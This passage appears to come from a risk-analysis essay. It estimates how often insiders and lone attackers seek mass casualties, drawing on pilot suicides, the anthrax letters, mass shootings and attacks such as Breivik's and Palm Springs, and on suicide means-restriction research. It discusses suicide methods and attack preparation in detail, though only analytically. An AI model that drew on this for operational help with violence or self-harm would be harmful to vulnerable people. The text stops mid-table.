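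## Pilots and scientists who turned their access against others

Aum's leaders wanted to kill and spent years trying to get the means, whereas airline pilots routinely fly full planes with which they could kill a hundred or more people within minutes. A rogue insider is someone who uses legitimate access to a dangerous tool or material to harm others. Because pilots and some laboratory scientists already have the ability to cause such harm, how often they attack is better evidence about motive than the behaviour of people who would first have to build a weapon.

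### Germanwings Flight 9525

On 24 March 2015 a Germanwings Airbus left Barcelona for Düsseldorf with 144 passengers and six crew. Half an hour into the flight the captain left the cockpit. The co-pilot, aged 27, set the plane to descend and kept the door locked. He didn't answer the air traffic controllers or the people banging on the door. About ten minutes later the plane hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing everyone on board. According to BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the official report by France's air accident investigators, the co-pilot acted deliberately and may have rehearsed on the outbound flight that morning.

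He had passed a demanding selection. In 2008 Lufthansa's training centre accepted 384 of 6,530 applicants after tests of reasoning, social skills and personality. That autumn he interrupted his training because of severe depression with suicidal thoughts. In July 2009 his psychiatrist declared him fully recovered, and Lufthansa's aeromedical centre gave him a medical certificate that would become invalid if the depression returned. The centre's doctors examined him regularly until July 2014. They knew his history and saw nothing that worried them, but the conditions of the certificate didn't require a psychiatrist to see him again.

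In December 2014 he began to complain of poor sleep and problems with his sight. Several eye specialists found no physical cause for the sight problems. In February a doctor diagnosed an anxiety disorder and a psychosomatic disorder. On 10 March, two weeks before the crash, the same doctor suspected psychosis and recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital. Doctors repeatedly signed him off work, but he didn't send the airline some of the certificates, including one that covered the day of the crash. He had flown on 35 days in the previous three months, and none of the pilots who flew with him had reported a concern.

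Between examinations, the system relied on pilots to report their own illnesses. BEA suggests several reasons why this pilot didn't. His illness had probably impaired his judgement. He had borrowed about €41,000 for his training, and his insurance would have covered roughly the cost of the training but not his lost future income. He would also have lost a career he had wanted badly. His doctors could have warned the authorities, but they probably assumed he would stay at home. Doctors who break confidentiality in Germany also face up to a year in prison, and the law's exception for imminent danger is vague.

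Most specialists BEA consulted didn't think extensive psychiatric tests for every pilot would be worthwhile. Nobody can predict the onset of a sudden psychosis, patients can hide symptoms, and the tests would ground healthy pilots. BEA thought it might help to check pilots with a history of mental illness more closely and to reduce what a pilot stands to lose by reporting symptoms honestly.

The cockpit doors that airlines strengthened against outsiders after the hijackings of 11 September 2001 made the Germanwings crash harder to stop. The pilot who crashed the plane was inside the cockpit, and the door kept everyone else out. On a JetBlue flight in 2012, by contrast, the captain began to rave about religion, left the cockpit and then tried to get back in. Passengers held him down while his first officer landed safely with the help of another captain who happened to be on board. Despite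 the Germanwings crash, BEA didn't recommend a new door design, because it considered attacks from the cabin the greater threat.

### Deliberate, disputed and unexplained crashes

Excluding terrorism, BEA found twelve earlier cases since 1980 in which a crew member had, or might have, endangered a flight deliberately or through a mental disorder. The table lists six of them and adds Germanwings. It omits five cases in which nobody died and a 2001 cargo flight in Alaska on which two people died. Tests found cocaine in the body of that flight's captain, but BEA reports no sign of a deliberate act.

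| Year | Airline | Deaths | What investigators established |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Japan Airlines | 24 | The captain, who had schizophrenia, forced the plane down |
| 1994 | Royal Air Maroc | 44 | The captain crashed deliberately |
| 1997 | SilkAir | 104 | No technical fault explained the crash, and the cause remained open |
| 1999 | Air Botswana | 1 | The pilot, alone on board, crashed deliberately |
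| 1999 | EgyptAir | 217 | The relief co-pilot put the plane into a dive, for unknown reasons |
| 2013 | LAM (Mozambique) | 33 | Someone set the plane to descend to the ground while the captain was alone in the cockpit |
| 2015 | Germanwings | 150 | The co-pilot crashed deliberately |

The evidence of intent varies a good deal. Egyptian authorities rejected the American account of the EgyptAir crash and blamed a mechanical fault. The Japanese captain caused his crash, but he may have been too ill to understand what he was doing.

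Press counts tend to be higher. Petersen (2025), in *800 Lives Lost*, ranks pilot suicide as the second greatest cause of commercial airline crashes since 2014. Germanwings accounts for only 150 of the 800 deaths in the title, so most must come from other crashes. Many people suspect a pilot in the March 2014 disappearance of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, which had 239 people on board, but Malaysia's official investigation ended in 2018 without establishing a cause. Suspicion also fell on the pilots of China Eastern Flight 5735, which crashed in 2022, killing 132 people. Counting suspected cases as confirmed makes pilots look more dangerous than the evidence warrants.

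### About one pilot in a million per year

Calculating a yearly rate from these cases also requires the number of pilots, which BEA doesn't give. If an average of 200,000 people worldwide worked as airline pilots between 1980 and March 2015, the total is about seven million pilot-years. The 200,000 figure is a guess, and the true average could easily be half or twice as large.

Six of the crashes in the table killed people other than the pilot. Over seven million pilot-years, that is about 0.9 cases per million pilots per year, or one pilot in 1.2 million each year. The next table shows how the rate changes with the number of pilots and with which cases are counted. The strictest count leaves out SilkAir and EgyptAir, while the broadest includes both, along with Air Botswana and Flight 370.

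| Cases counted | 100,000 pilots | 200,000 pilots | 400,000 pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.1 per million | 0.6 per million | 0.3 per million |
| 6 | 1.7 per million | 0.9 per million | 0.4 per million |
| 8 | 2.3 per million | 1.1 per million | 0.6 per million |

Because there are so few cases, chance also affects the estimate. Allowing for it with a 95 per cent interval widens the range to between about 0.1 and 4.5 per million.

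At the middle rate, about one pilot in 40,000 would deliberately crash a plane during a thirty-year career. That rate is about three times the 0.3 in a million that Righetti assumed for attempts by biologists able to start an epidemic. If a million people could end civilization and were as likely to do it as pilots are to crash deliberately, Sotos's formula would give a median survival time of less than a year. The probability in his formula, P, also includes accidents. But most of these pilots don't seem to have wanted anything like the end of civilization.

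### Pilots who wanted to die

Private pilots can crash without killing anyone else, and most of those who crash on purpose do so alone. *Aircraft-Assisted Pilot Suicides in the United States, 2003-2012* (Lewis, Forster and colleagues, 2014) found that eight of 2,758 fatal accidents were suicides, as India TV reports. Only the pilot died in seven of the eight, and a passenger also died in the other. A second study counted 24 suicides among 7,244 fatal crashes from 1993 to 2012, most of them on private flights, according to East Idaho News' *Germanwings Crash*. Smithsonian Magazine quotes the study's researchers as saying this is probably an underestimate.

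Private pilots often fly alone, but *Suicide by Aircraft* (2019) found that those who killed themselves were much less likely to have someone else on board than those in unintentional crashes. Nearly half of the suicidal pilots had domestic or social problems, and 40 per cent were in legal trouble. These are common reasons for despair and have little to do with a wish to kill strangers.

About 600,000 people held American pilot certificates during those ten years, so the eight suicides come to roughly 1.3 per million pilots per year, not far from the 0.9 for airline pilots. Only one of the eight killed anyone else, a rate of about 0.2 per million. One case is too few for a firm comparison, but airline pilots may kill more people because they almost never fly alone, rather than because they are more malicious.

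The Germanwings co-pilot could have killed himself without killing the 149 other people on board, and he had ten minutes to change his mind, so their deaths were not an accident. BEA mentions Edwin Shneidman's idea that suicidal people's thinking narrows, like tunnel vision, which might explain why the co-pilot didn't respond to the knocking on the cockpit door. But at the very least, the passengers' lives didn't matter enough to him to stop him. There is no sign that he wanted to kill as many people as possible, since he crashed in thinly populated mountains and nobody on the ground died.

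Very few suicidal pilots seem to crash an airliner with people on board. In 2001 the American suicide rate was 10.6 per 100,000 people. If airline pilots killed themselves even half as often as that, about sixty would die in other ways for each one who crashed an occupied airliner. This comparison does not show whether the pilots who did crash would have harmed anyone if they had lacked access to a plane.

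The rate for pilots is a poor estimate of mass-casualty intent. Most of the pilots counted probably wanted to die, and their job let them do it in minutes with no extra preparation. A pathogen would be much less useful to such a person, who would have to work for months on something that might not kill them.

BEA's list also leaves out the pilots who most clearly wanted many deaths. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, about five times as many as died in the table's seven crashes together. The men who flew those planes were not airline employees and had learned to fly in order to attack, so no airline's selection or medical examination could have stopped them. Someone who learned biology from an AI for the same purpose would also avoid professional screening.

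### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to two United States senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The dead were a photo editor in Florida, two postal workers in Washington, a hospital employee in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut. None of the recovered letters was addressed to any of them. Another 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution.

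The US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) blames the anthrax mailings on Ivins, the biodefence researcher whom Amodei names as an exception to his rule. Investigators considered more than 1,000 suspects over seven years. In 2002 the public learned that they were interested in Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the same army institute as Ivins. They later cleared Hatfill because genetic tests traced the anthrax to a flask he had never had access to. Ivins had created the flask's contents and maintained it. The department also says that he worked suspicious hours in the laboratory just before each mailing, habitually posted packages under false names, and made remarks that it interprets as signs of guilt. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so the case never went to trial.

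The department says the genetic work identified the flask conclusively. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, reviewed the work in February 2011 and found that the scientific evidence alone could not definitively establish where the anthrax had come from. The case against Ivins therefore depends heavily on the circumstantial evidence. His lawyer said there was "absolutely no evidence he did anything", and Rush Holt, the congressman for the area where the letters were posted, doubted the FBI's evidence would stand up in court, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters*.

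If Ivins did send the letters, he probably wasn't trying to kill as many people as possible. He had worked on the anthrax vaccine for twenty years and feared the programme was ending, and the attacks revived it. Officials quoted by The Washington Times (2008) thought he might have wanted to show how important the vaccine was, though the newspaper adds that nobody will ever know his motive for sure. For that, he needed fear and publicity more than deaths. The first letters told readers to take penicillin and the later ones said they contained anthrax, so both gave people a reason to seek treatment.

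The later letters also told the reader "you die now", and anyone who posts anthrax must expect that someone may die. The sender may not have foreseen that the anthrax would kill postal workers, but that would make the crime more reckless, not less serious. The letters fall between the argument from malice and the argument from carelessness, since the sender was willing to endanger people and may have misjudged how far the danger would spread.

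The government's theory is that Ivins needed an anthrax scare to show the value of an anthrax vaccine. If so, he had no reason to want a contagious agent, and an epidemic could have killed his own family. Amodei instead attributes the lack of a contagious agent to a lack of ability.

A single uncertain case can't provide a useful rate for scientists. If 1,000 people had similar access for 25 years and one of them attacked, the rate would be 40 attacks per million people per year, far above the rate for pilots. But the 95 per cent interval would run from about 1 to more than 200, so scientists with such access could be as safe as pilots or much more dangerous.

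### Screening and having a lot to lose

The record of insiders is consistent with Amodei's claim that skill and destructive motive are negatively correlated. In a given year, about one in a million airline pilots deliberately harms their passengers. But confirming the correlation would require a rate for unskilled people with equally deadly means, and few unskilled people have such means. Car drivers are perhaps the closest group, but a car can kill far fewer people than an airliner.

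Even if insiders are less dangerous than other people, skill may not be the reason. The Germanwings co-pilot's instructors rated him above standard, and the Justice Department considered Ivins one of very few researchers in the country able to make the material in the letters. Airlines also select and examine their pilots and seat them next to a colleague. If these precautions keep out or stop nine of every ten people who would otherwise crash a plane, the rate without them would be about 9 in a million rather than 0.9. The crash figures include only people who got through, so they don't show how many others the precautions stopped, if any.

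Some evidence suggests that the medical checks remove few people. Norway issues or renews about 3,000 of the medical certificates that airline pilots need each year, and about 60 applicants fail, including those who fail because of a physical illness. People who fail can also remain dangerous. The Air Botswana pilot had already lost the right to fly for medical reasons when he crashed.

Amodei expects restraint partly because skilled people fear losing a good career. That fear probably does keep many of them out of trouble, but it seems to have had the opposite effect in these two cases. The co-pilot probably hid his illness because he feared losing his licence. If the government is right about Ivins, he attacked because his life's work was about to end. A good career restrains people only while they expect to keep it, and screening that threatens their career gives them a reason to hide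 their problems.

Most people who gained a comparable ability from AI would not have passed a selection process or medical examination, and they would have no colleague beside them, so their rate of attack could be higher than the pilots'. But their task would be longer and less certain, which would attract few of the suicidal people who make up most of the pilots' figure. Nobody has measured either effect, so their rate could be above or below one in a million.

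## Lone attackers who sought the highest death toll

Most people who try to kill strangers have no special access to anything dangerous and use guns, vehicles, fire or homemade bombs. Many of them want particular people dead, but a smaller number want to kill as many people as they can. No employer or medical examiner screened these attackers, so they are a better guide than pilots to how someone might behave after gaining a dangerous ability from AI. How long and how well they prepared also gives some idea of how many could have used a weapon that takes months of skilled work.

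### What the databases count

The Violence Project's *Research Database* lists 202 mass shootings in the United States from 1966 to 2025. They killed 1,446 people, or about seven per attack. The National Institute of Justice, which supported the database, defines these mass shootings as public shootings that kill four or more people. The table sorts the latest 25 entries, from March 2021 to August 2025, by number of deaths.

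| Deaths in the attack | Attacks | Total deaths | Attacks with evidence of planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 36 | 5 |
| 5 to 9 | 12 | 76 | 8 |
| 10 to 21 | 4 | 60 | 2 |

Four attacks account for more than a third of the deaths. Planning made no visible difference to the toll. The 15 attackers who left evidence of planning killed an average of 6.8 people, and the nine who left none killed an average of 7.3. The sample is small, and some of the nine may have planned without leaving evidence.

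The database includes only attacks with at least four deaths, whatever the attacker intended. It therefore includes a man who kills four relatives of his former wife in a shop but leaves out a teenager who hopes to kill hundreds and kills two.

Other definitions give very different totals. The database had 172 shooters for 1966 to 2019. According to PsyPost (2019), the criminologist Jason Silva found 308 for almost the same years, after leaving out gang and drug shootings and murders within families. For 2025, the Violence Project counts two attacks. *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (Zoschak and Keneally, 2026) lists 74 incidents, because it includes every weapon, attacks that killed nobody, and 35 plots that were never carried out. It also includes the year's deadliest attack, in which a supporter of the Islamic State drove into a crowd in New Orleans and killed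 14 people. The Violence Project leaves that attack out because the victims were killed by a vehicle. However, the review includes only incidents with some link to extremism, online radicalisation or grievance.

### How many wanted as many deaths as possible

Zoschak and Keneally judge that in 30 per cent of their incidents, about 22, the attackers or plotters had no specific target and sought the maximum harm. In a US population of about 340 million, that is roughly 0.065 incidents per million people per year. The middle estimate for airline pilots was about fourteen times higher, but most of those pilots probably wanted to die more than they wanted to kill.

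If the rate stayed the same for sixty years, about four people in a million would attempt or plan such an attack. Bostrom thought it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a weapon of mass destruction whatever the punishment. The American figure suggests his guess was not absurd, but that figure covers people who wanted to kill a crowd, often at a school, and some of them would surely have been unwilling to kill a million strangers.

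It also provides a check on Righetti's assumption that 0.01 in a million able people without a scientific background would attempt a biological attack each year. For that to be right, about one in six or seven of these maximum-harm attackers would have to choose a virus if they could. That seems high for a group that mostly uses guns, though some biological attackers would come from other groups, such as terrorists who hate one particular country.

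This evidence covers a single year and depends on researchers' judgements about motive. Many of the suspects have not stood trial, some plots would have failed, and other plots presumably went undetected. In January 2025, Zoschak and Keneally also improved their method of finding incidents, which may explain part of the 27 per cent rise since 2024.

The desire for fame is easier to study than the desire for a record death toll, because attackers who want fame leave evidence of it. Silva classified 45 of his 308 shooters, or 15 per cent, as fame-seekers. Of the shooters in the Violence Project's data, 26 per cent left a manifesto, video or similar material, and 26 per cent had shown an interest in earlier mass shootings. Wanting attention is different from wanting the most deaths, though some attackers want both, since a high toll brings more coverage. Maurizio Porfiri of New York University,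 who studied 189 shootings, told PsyPost (2023) that fame-seekers are the most lethal mass shooters.

### Las Vegas and Columbine

Stephen Paddock is the closest example of an attacker who wanted a high death toll but had no cause to advance. On 1 October 2017 he fired from a hotel window in Las Vegas into a crowd of about 22,000 people at a music festival. He killed 58 people that night, and two more later died of their injuries. He was 64 and had made money in property. He had spent about a year buying weapons and researching large open-air events, told nobody his plans, and had no accomplice.

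The Las Vegas police closed their investigation in 2018 without finding a motive. A panel of FBI behavioural analysts reported in January 2019 that there was no single or clear motive, and no religious, political or social aim. The panel thought the gunman had wanted to die and to gain some infamy.

Paddock's case counts against the view that people with mass-casualty intent are too impatient for a long project. He prepared for a massacre alone for about a year, without a movement to sustain him. However, his preparation consisted mostly of buying equipment and choosing a location. He never had to learn a difficult skill or start again after months of failure, so it is hard to say whether he would have persisted in a laboratory.

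The two students who attacked Columbine High School in Colorado in April 1999 wanted to kill far more people than they did. They killed 13 people, and a woman they had paralysed died in 2025. Their plan depended on bombs in the school cafeteria, where investigators estimated there were nearly 500 people, but the bombs failed. Their writings, which go back about a year before the attack, describe killing on a much larger scale, and one of the students wrote that he wanted humanity gone.

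Their intent and about a year of preparation were not enough, because they lacked technical competence and had no way to find out that their bombs wouldn't work. Amodei fears that an AI tutor would fill this gap. Even with such help, they might not have made a pathogen, since they chose their own school as their target and much of what they wrote was about people they knew.

### Breivik and Kaczynski

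Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway on 22 July 2011, more than any of the gunmen in the American database. He set off a bomb outside government offices in Oslo, which killed eight people, then shot 69 at a summer camp for the Labour Party's youth wing on the island of Utøya. In August 2012 the Oslo district court found him sane and sentenced him to preventive detention, with a minimum of ten years and an initial maximum of 21.

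He prepared for at least two years and lived on a rented farm for the last few months to build the bomb. He had money, privacy and written instructions, but he testified that he made only one of the three bombs he wanted because the work was much harder than he had expected. He replaced the other two with a method that took less skill and killed most of his victims.

Breivik told the court that he had meant to kill everyone on the island. But he picked the island because members of a particular political party were there, and he believed he was defending Norway and Europe against Islam. His manifesto discussed biological and nuclear weapons, but a contagious disease would also have killed the people he claimed to be saving.

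Kaczynski had more ability than any of these men, but he mostly wanted to kill one person at a time, which required less ability than their plans did. Between 1978 and 1995 he mailed or planted 16 bombs, which killed three people and injured 23. His targets were mostly academics and people in business whom he associated with modern technology. He had been an assistant professor of mathematics at Berkeley, and he lived alone in a Montana cabin while he built and tested his bombs. Still, his first killing came more than seven years after his first bomb.

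He was not always so selective. In 1979 he put a bomb on an airliner, which filled the cabin with smoke but didn't bring it down. In a 1995 letter to *The New York Times*, he wrote that he had expected most of the passengers to be business people and that he was now glad the attempt had failed. The attempt makes it less certain that he would have refused a weapon like the one Joy imagined. He wanted industrial society to collapse and accepted that many people would die as a result. His record does show that a lone killer can have the patience for a project of many years. He also needed years of trial and error to make a fairly simple weapon work, and help with diagnosing failures would presumably have shortened that time.

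### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025 Guy Bartkus, aged 25, drove a car bomb to the American Reproductive Centers, a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and detonated it. The explosion killed him and injured four other people (Los Angeles Times, 2025). It also gutted the clinic and threw debris across 250 yards. *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) reports that the clinic was closed at the time and that its stored embryos survived. Officials called the attack terrorism.

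Bartkus believed that nobody should be born without their consent and that not existing is best. The first belief is anti-natalism, the view that having children is wrong. The second is close to pro-mortalism, the view that death is better for people than continuing to live. The Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* names both as his motives.

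The press release also describes the case against Daniel Park, 32, from Kent, Washington, who shared these views and had met Bartkus in online forums. Prosecutors alleged that Park sent Bartkus a large quantity of explosive ingredients in January, stayed at his house from 25 January to 8 February, and ran experiments with him in a garage. Park allegedly paid for another shipment days before the attack. Four days after the attack, he flew to Europe. Poland detained him on 30 May and sent him back. Federal agents arrested him in New York, and prosecutors charged him with providing and attempting to provide material support to terrorists, which carries up to 15 years in prison. Park died in federal custody that June, before the case went to trial.

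Three days before Park arrived, Bartkus used an AI chat program to research how to make powerful explosions, according to records from the program that investigators obtained. It is unclear from the records whether the answers taught him anything he couldn't have found with a search engine. AI was at most one of several kinds of help, since he also had a partner who brought materials and, if the allegations are true, worked beside him for two weeks.

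Nearly four months passed between that research and the bombing. By Righetti's figures, fewer than a third of people who work on such a project for a month will continue for that long. Bartkus was therefore more persistent than most, and the friend who shared his beliefs may have helped him keep going.

Of all these attackers, Bartkus had the beliefs closest to omnicidal intent, because an argument that non-existence is best applies to everyone, but he killed only himself. He chose a building that stood for procreation, on a day when it was closed, although he could have driven somewhere crowded. Perhaps he didn't want to kill people who were already alive, or perhaps a small massacre seemed pointless to him because billions of people would still go on having children. The second possibility is more worrying, because it would make him an example of the person Torres describes, whose restraint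 with a weak weapon does not predict what they would do with one that could kill everyone.

### Nihilistic violent extremism

In spring 2025 federal law enforcement began to use the term "nihilistic violent extremism" in court documents. It covers people who commit crimes for political, social or religious goals that come mainly from "a hatred of society at large and a desire to bring about its collapse". Taken literally, this definition describes much of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, so it would be very useful to know how many such people there are.

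The FBI's figures don't show how many lone attackers sought the highest death toll. In September 2025 its director, Kash Patel, told the Senate that the bureau had 1,700 domestic terrorism investigations, "a large chunk" of them nihilistic, as quoted in Phillips's *FBI’s Patel confirms 1,700 domestic terrorism cases being investigated* (2025). IANS's *US* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the deputy director, Christopher Raia, said the bureau had more than 1,474 pending nihilistic cases, and it reports a rise of about 85 per cent during the year. That is about ninety times the 16 nihilistic plots and attacks that Zoschak and Keneally found in 2025.

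Most of the difference probably comes from other kinds of crime. Many of the cases involve 764, an online network whose members befriend children, blackmail them and push them into harming themselves. The Washington Examiner's *FBI sees dramatic rise in ‘nihilistic violent extremism’ arrests this year* reports that arrests increased by nearly 500 per cent during 2025, and that most were connected with 764. Few of these crimes are attempts at mass murder. The FBI cautions that some members of such networks want sexual gratification, status or company and have no nihilistic motive.

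Experts disagree about whether "nihilistic violent extremism" should exist as a category. Ware (2025), in *A Terrorism of Vengeance*, thinks it fits many recent attacks, including school shootings, that don't fit labels such as left-wing and right-wing. Clifford (2026), in *'Nihilistic Violent Extremism' Isn't a Thing* (reprinted by Homeland Security Newswire), wants to abandon the category and points out that officials have applied it to neo-Nazis, extortionists, hackers and mass shooters alike. An essay in Just Security argues that the definition is both too broad and too narrow. The definition requires a social or political goal, but the attackers often just want a certain number of victims, or notoriety among their peers.

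In one of the first cases, prosecutors used the new term for a Wisconsin teenager who murdered his parents as part of a plan to start a civil war, but Zoschak and Keneally classify the same crime as white supremacist.

Attackers' own statements are more direct evidence of hatred for humanity, though still weak. According to a summary by Al Jazeera, The Washington Post examined 17 attacks between July 2024 and December 2025 whose perpetrators left a written explanation, and it classed at least six as nihilistic. One was by a 15-year-old girl in Madison, Wisconsin. She described human beings in general as filth, but she attacked her own school, where she killed a teacher and a fellow pupil and then herself.

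The 16 nihilistic incidents of 2025 led to six deaths, all in school attacks by people linked to the True Crime Community, an online subculture that idolises mass killers. Zoschak and Keneally found that attackers with an ideology were considerably more sophisticated than nihilistic ones. Other nihilistic incidents were attempts to impress members of 764, including a series of fires that police say a 12-year-old set to join the group. People who want standing in a group like this are unlikely to want everyone dead.

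### Patience, skill and imitation

Few of these attackers seem to have had the patience that a demanding weapon would require. The Violence Project reports evidence of significant planning for 31 per cent of the attackers it covers. The share is higher in the latest entries, perhaps because investigators can now search phones and online accounts. But planning a shooting may take only a few weeks, and Paddock's year of planning was exceptional.

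Suicidal thoughts are another obstacle. The database records suicidal thoughts or past attempts for 69 per cent of the shooters, and, as with the suicidal pilots, a slow and uncertain project would suit few of them. Nearly half of the shooters also told somebody about their plans, which is a greater risk to a long project than to a short one.

The database lists 64 per cent of the attackers as having at least finished high school. That is well below the figure for American adults in general, partly because some of the attackers were still at school. It fits Amodei's suspicion that people with the motive are less likely than others to have the skill. It also means most of these attackers would need a great deal of help.

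Attackers' choice of weapon suggests that they imitate earlier attackers more than they calculate which method would kill the most people. Firearms appeared in 69 per cent of the incidents that Zoschak and Keneally studied and vehicles in 8 per cent, although cars are at least as easy to get. In 1990 a man angry with his former girlfriend started a fire at the Happy Land social club in New York and killed 87 people, more than any American mass shooter has. Few later fame-seekers have copied him, whereas Columbine has had many imitators. Gun laws and the supply of guns explain part of the American pattern, but they do not explain why people who say they want the highest death toll so rarely consider methods other than guns.

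The habit could change, though. Porfiri's study suggests that fame-seekers vary their attacks to attract attention, because a shooting that resembles the last one gets less coverage. So far they have mostly varied the place and the victims.

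## Whether access to lethal means creates harm that would not otherwise happen

The lobbying arm of America's National Rifle Association quotes a professor who wrote in 2012 that mass killers plan methodically, "finding the means no matter what laws or other impediments" the state puts in front of them (NRA-ILA, 2026). If he is right, easier access to weapons changes how these people kill, but not whether they do.

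Mass killings are too rare to provide a good test of whether access to lethal means creates additional harm. Suicide is much more common, and governments have several times made a widely used method less deadly or harder to reach. Public health researchers call this means restriction, because it changes the means but not people's motives. They worry about substitution, where people who can no longer use one method switch to another.

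Researchers can rarely observe individuals switching methods, so they compare the fall in suicides by the restricted method with any rise in suicides by other methods, or they look at total suicides, which include those of people who switched. If everyone's intent were fixed and the alternatives were just as deadly, the total would stay the same. According to *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012*, the amount of switching and its effect on the total depend on how deadly the restricted method is, how deadly the alternative is, and how strongly the person wants to die. A restriction can therefore save people who never try another method and people who try one but survive.

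### Britain's domestic gas

In the early 1960s the gas piped into British homes was poisonous, and it accounted for 40 per cent of suicides in England and Wales. Over the next decade or so the industry changed how it produced gas, for reasons unrelated to suicide, and the supply gradually became much less toxic.

In *The coal gas story*, Kreitman (1976) analysed suicide rates by age and sex from 1960 to 1971. Gas suicides fell in every group as the gas became safer. Kreitman thought neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary agencies could have produced such a change. But suicides by other methods generally rose, markedly in some groups.

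*The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that annual suicides in England and Wales still fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they kept rising in most other European countries. Gas accounted for 40 per cent of the 1963 total, or about 2,290 suicides, and nearly all of these had disappeared by 1975. The total fell by 2,021, so suicides by other methods must have risen by about 265, which puts substitution at roughly 12 per cent of the gas suicides.

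That estimate assumes that suicides by other methods would otherwise have stayed at their 1963 level, so it could be too high or too low. Unemployment was rising, and *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain* (Kreitman and Platt) found that suicides by methods other than gas closely tracked unemployment from 1955 to 1980. Some of the 265 extra deaths might therefore have happened anyway. But *Method availability and the prevention of suicide* (Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel, 2000) found that among older men most other methods became less common too. Safer gas can't easily explain that, so something else was probably helping older men, and it may have hidden some switching from gas to other methods. Among women and younger men, a rise in one other method partly offset the fall in gas suicides.

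Evidence from outside England is less favourable than the English totals. In Scotland and the Netherlands, safer gas had a smaller effect on overall suicide rates. Clark and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity*, thought a general rise in suicide had masked the benefit there, but they couldn't rule out substitution. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* covers 13 countries, counting the parts of the United Kingdom separately. Gas suicides fell in all of them. Suicides by other methods rose by 25 to 66 per cent in eight, including England, fell in two and stayed about the same in three. The English totals for 1963 and 1975 imply a rise of only about 8 per cent, so the size of the rise evidently depends a good deal on which years one compares.

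### Pesticide bans in Sri Lanka

Sri Lanka had one of the world's highest suicide rates in the mid-1990s, and pesticides accounted for about 80 per cent of the deaths. The government banned the most toxic products in stages. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* (Knipe, Chang and colleagues, 2017) used police records to study a round of bans that began in 2008. Between 2011 and 2015 the suicide rate fell from 18.3 to 14.3 per 100,000 people. The rate of suicide by pesticide halved, from 8.5 to 4.2, while the rate for all other methods rose slightly, from 9.9 to 10.1.

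This looks like almost no substitution, but suicides by other methods had been falling before the bans, so holding steady was a rise against the trend. When Knipe and colleagues extended the trend from 2001 to 2010 forward, they found 937 fewer pesticide suicides than expected in 2015 and 394 more by other methods. On those figures, other methods replaced about 42 per cent of the deaths that the bans prevented. (The paper's text puts the rise at 645, but its table has 394, which fits better with its separate estimate that total suicides were 495 below the trend.)

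Projecting a trend five years ahead is risky, and the study had no similar country without bans for comparison. Knipe and colleagues did check unemployment, alcohol consumption and total pesticide use, and none could account for the sudden drop.

*Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka* (Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues, 2024) covers 79,780 patients at ten hospitals. After the bans, pesticides' share of all self-poisonings fell by 18 per cent, while the proportion of pesticide patients who died fell by 67 per cent. The bans helped mostly because more people survived, and much less because fewer people used pesticides. The government later restricted some less toxic pesticides for reasons unrelated to self-harm. Poisonings didn't fall, and the death rate among pesticide patients rose, perhaps because some of them had switched to more toxic products.

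Substitution may also take longer than five years to appear. Bandara, Wickrama and colleagues (2024), in *Reflections on the trends of suicide in Sri Lanka, 1997–2022*, found that the overall suicide rate fell from 38 per 100,000 in 1997 to 15 in 2022, but that the rate among men rose from 2016 because another method was becoming more common. They think delayed substitution and the country's economic troubles may have contributed to this rise. The overall rate was still far below its level before the bans.

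### Barriers at high-risk sites

Authorities have put up barriers at some of the public places where many suicides occur. Opponents often argue that people will go somewhere else. *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested this by pooling studies from 16 such sites.

| Where the researchers counted suicides | Change after the barrier | 95 per cent interval |
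|---|---|---|
| At the site itself | −91% | −96% to −79% |
| At similar places nearby | −1% | −28% to +38% |
| At places of another or unspecified kind | +19% | −10% to +58% |
| Everywhere, by any method | −3% | −17% to +14% |

Too and colleagues conclude that the argument about people going elsewhere is "likely to be false". Their results are evidence against a large shift to similar places nearby, but they provide little evidence about the total number of suicides. Such sites account for about 1 per cent of all suicides in Australia. Even if barriers prevented all of those deaths and nobody switched to another place or method, the total would fall by about 1 per cent, too small a change to detect with an interval as wide as the one in the last row.

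An earlier pooled analysis found a 44 per cent rise at nearby sites. According to Too and colleagues, an older study from Toronto accounted for most of that rise, and the same researchers no longer found a change elsewhere when they looked at a longer period. One city's results could move the pooled figure that much because so few sites have been studied well.

Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, assessed 20 systematic reviews covering 179 studies. They rated 12 of the reviews "critically low" in quality, often because the reviewers had not registered a plan in advance or listed the studies they excluded. Steeg and colleagues still judged that barriers work and that pesticide bans reduce both pesticide suicides and total suicides. For gas, they found evidence that people switched to other methods, and for guns they found small effects and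 weak studies.

The usual explanation for these results is that a suicidal crisis tends to be short. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* describes the aim of restriction as delaying an attempt until the period of highest risk has passed. Many people also seem to have a particular method in mind and don't readily accept another.

### When a new method spreads

Restriction studies show what happens when a method disappears, whereas AI would add one. *Suicide epidemics* looks at three periods when suicides by a newly emerging method multiplied: England and Wales from 1919 to 1935 and from 1975 to 1992, and Taiwan from 1999 to 2006. With men and women counted separately, total suicide rates rose in five of the six cases. They would have stayed level if people who were going to die anyway had merely changed methods.

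The next table compares two of those cases with the gas and pesticide results. The last column gives the change in other methods as a share of the change in the affected method. This share would be 100 per cent if intent were fixed and every method were equally deadly.

| Case | Affected method | Other methods | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer gas, England and Wales, 1963 to 1975 | About 2,290 fewer deaths a year | About 265 more | 12% |
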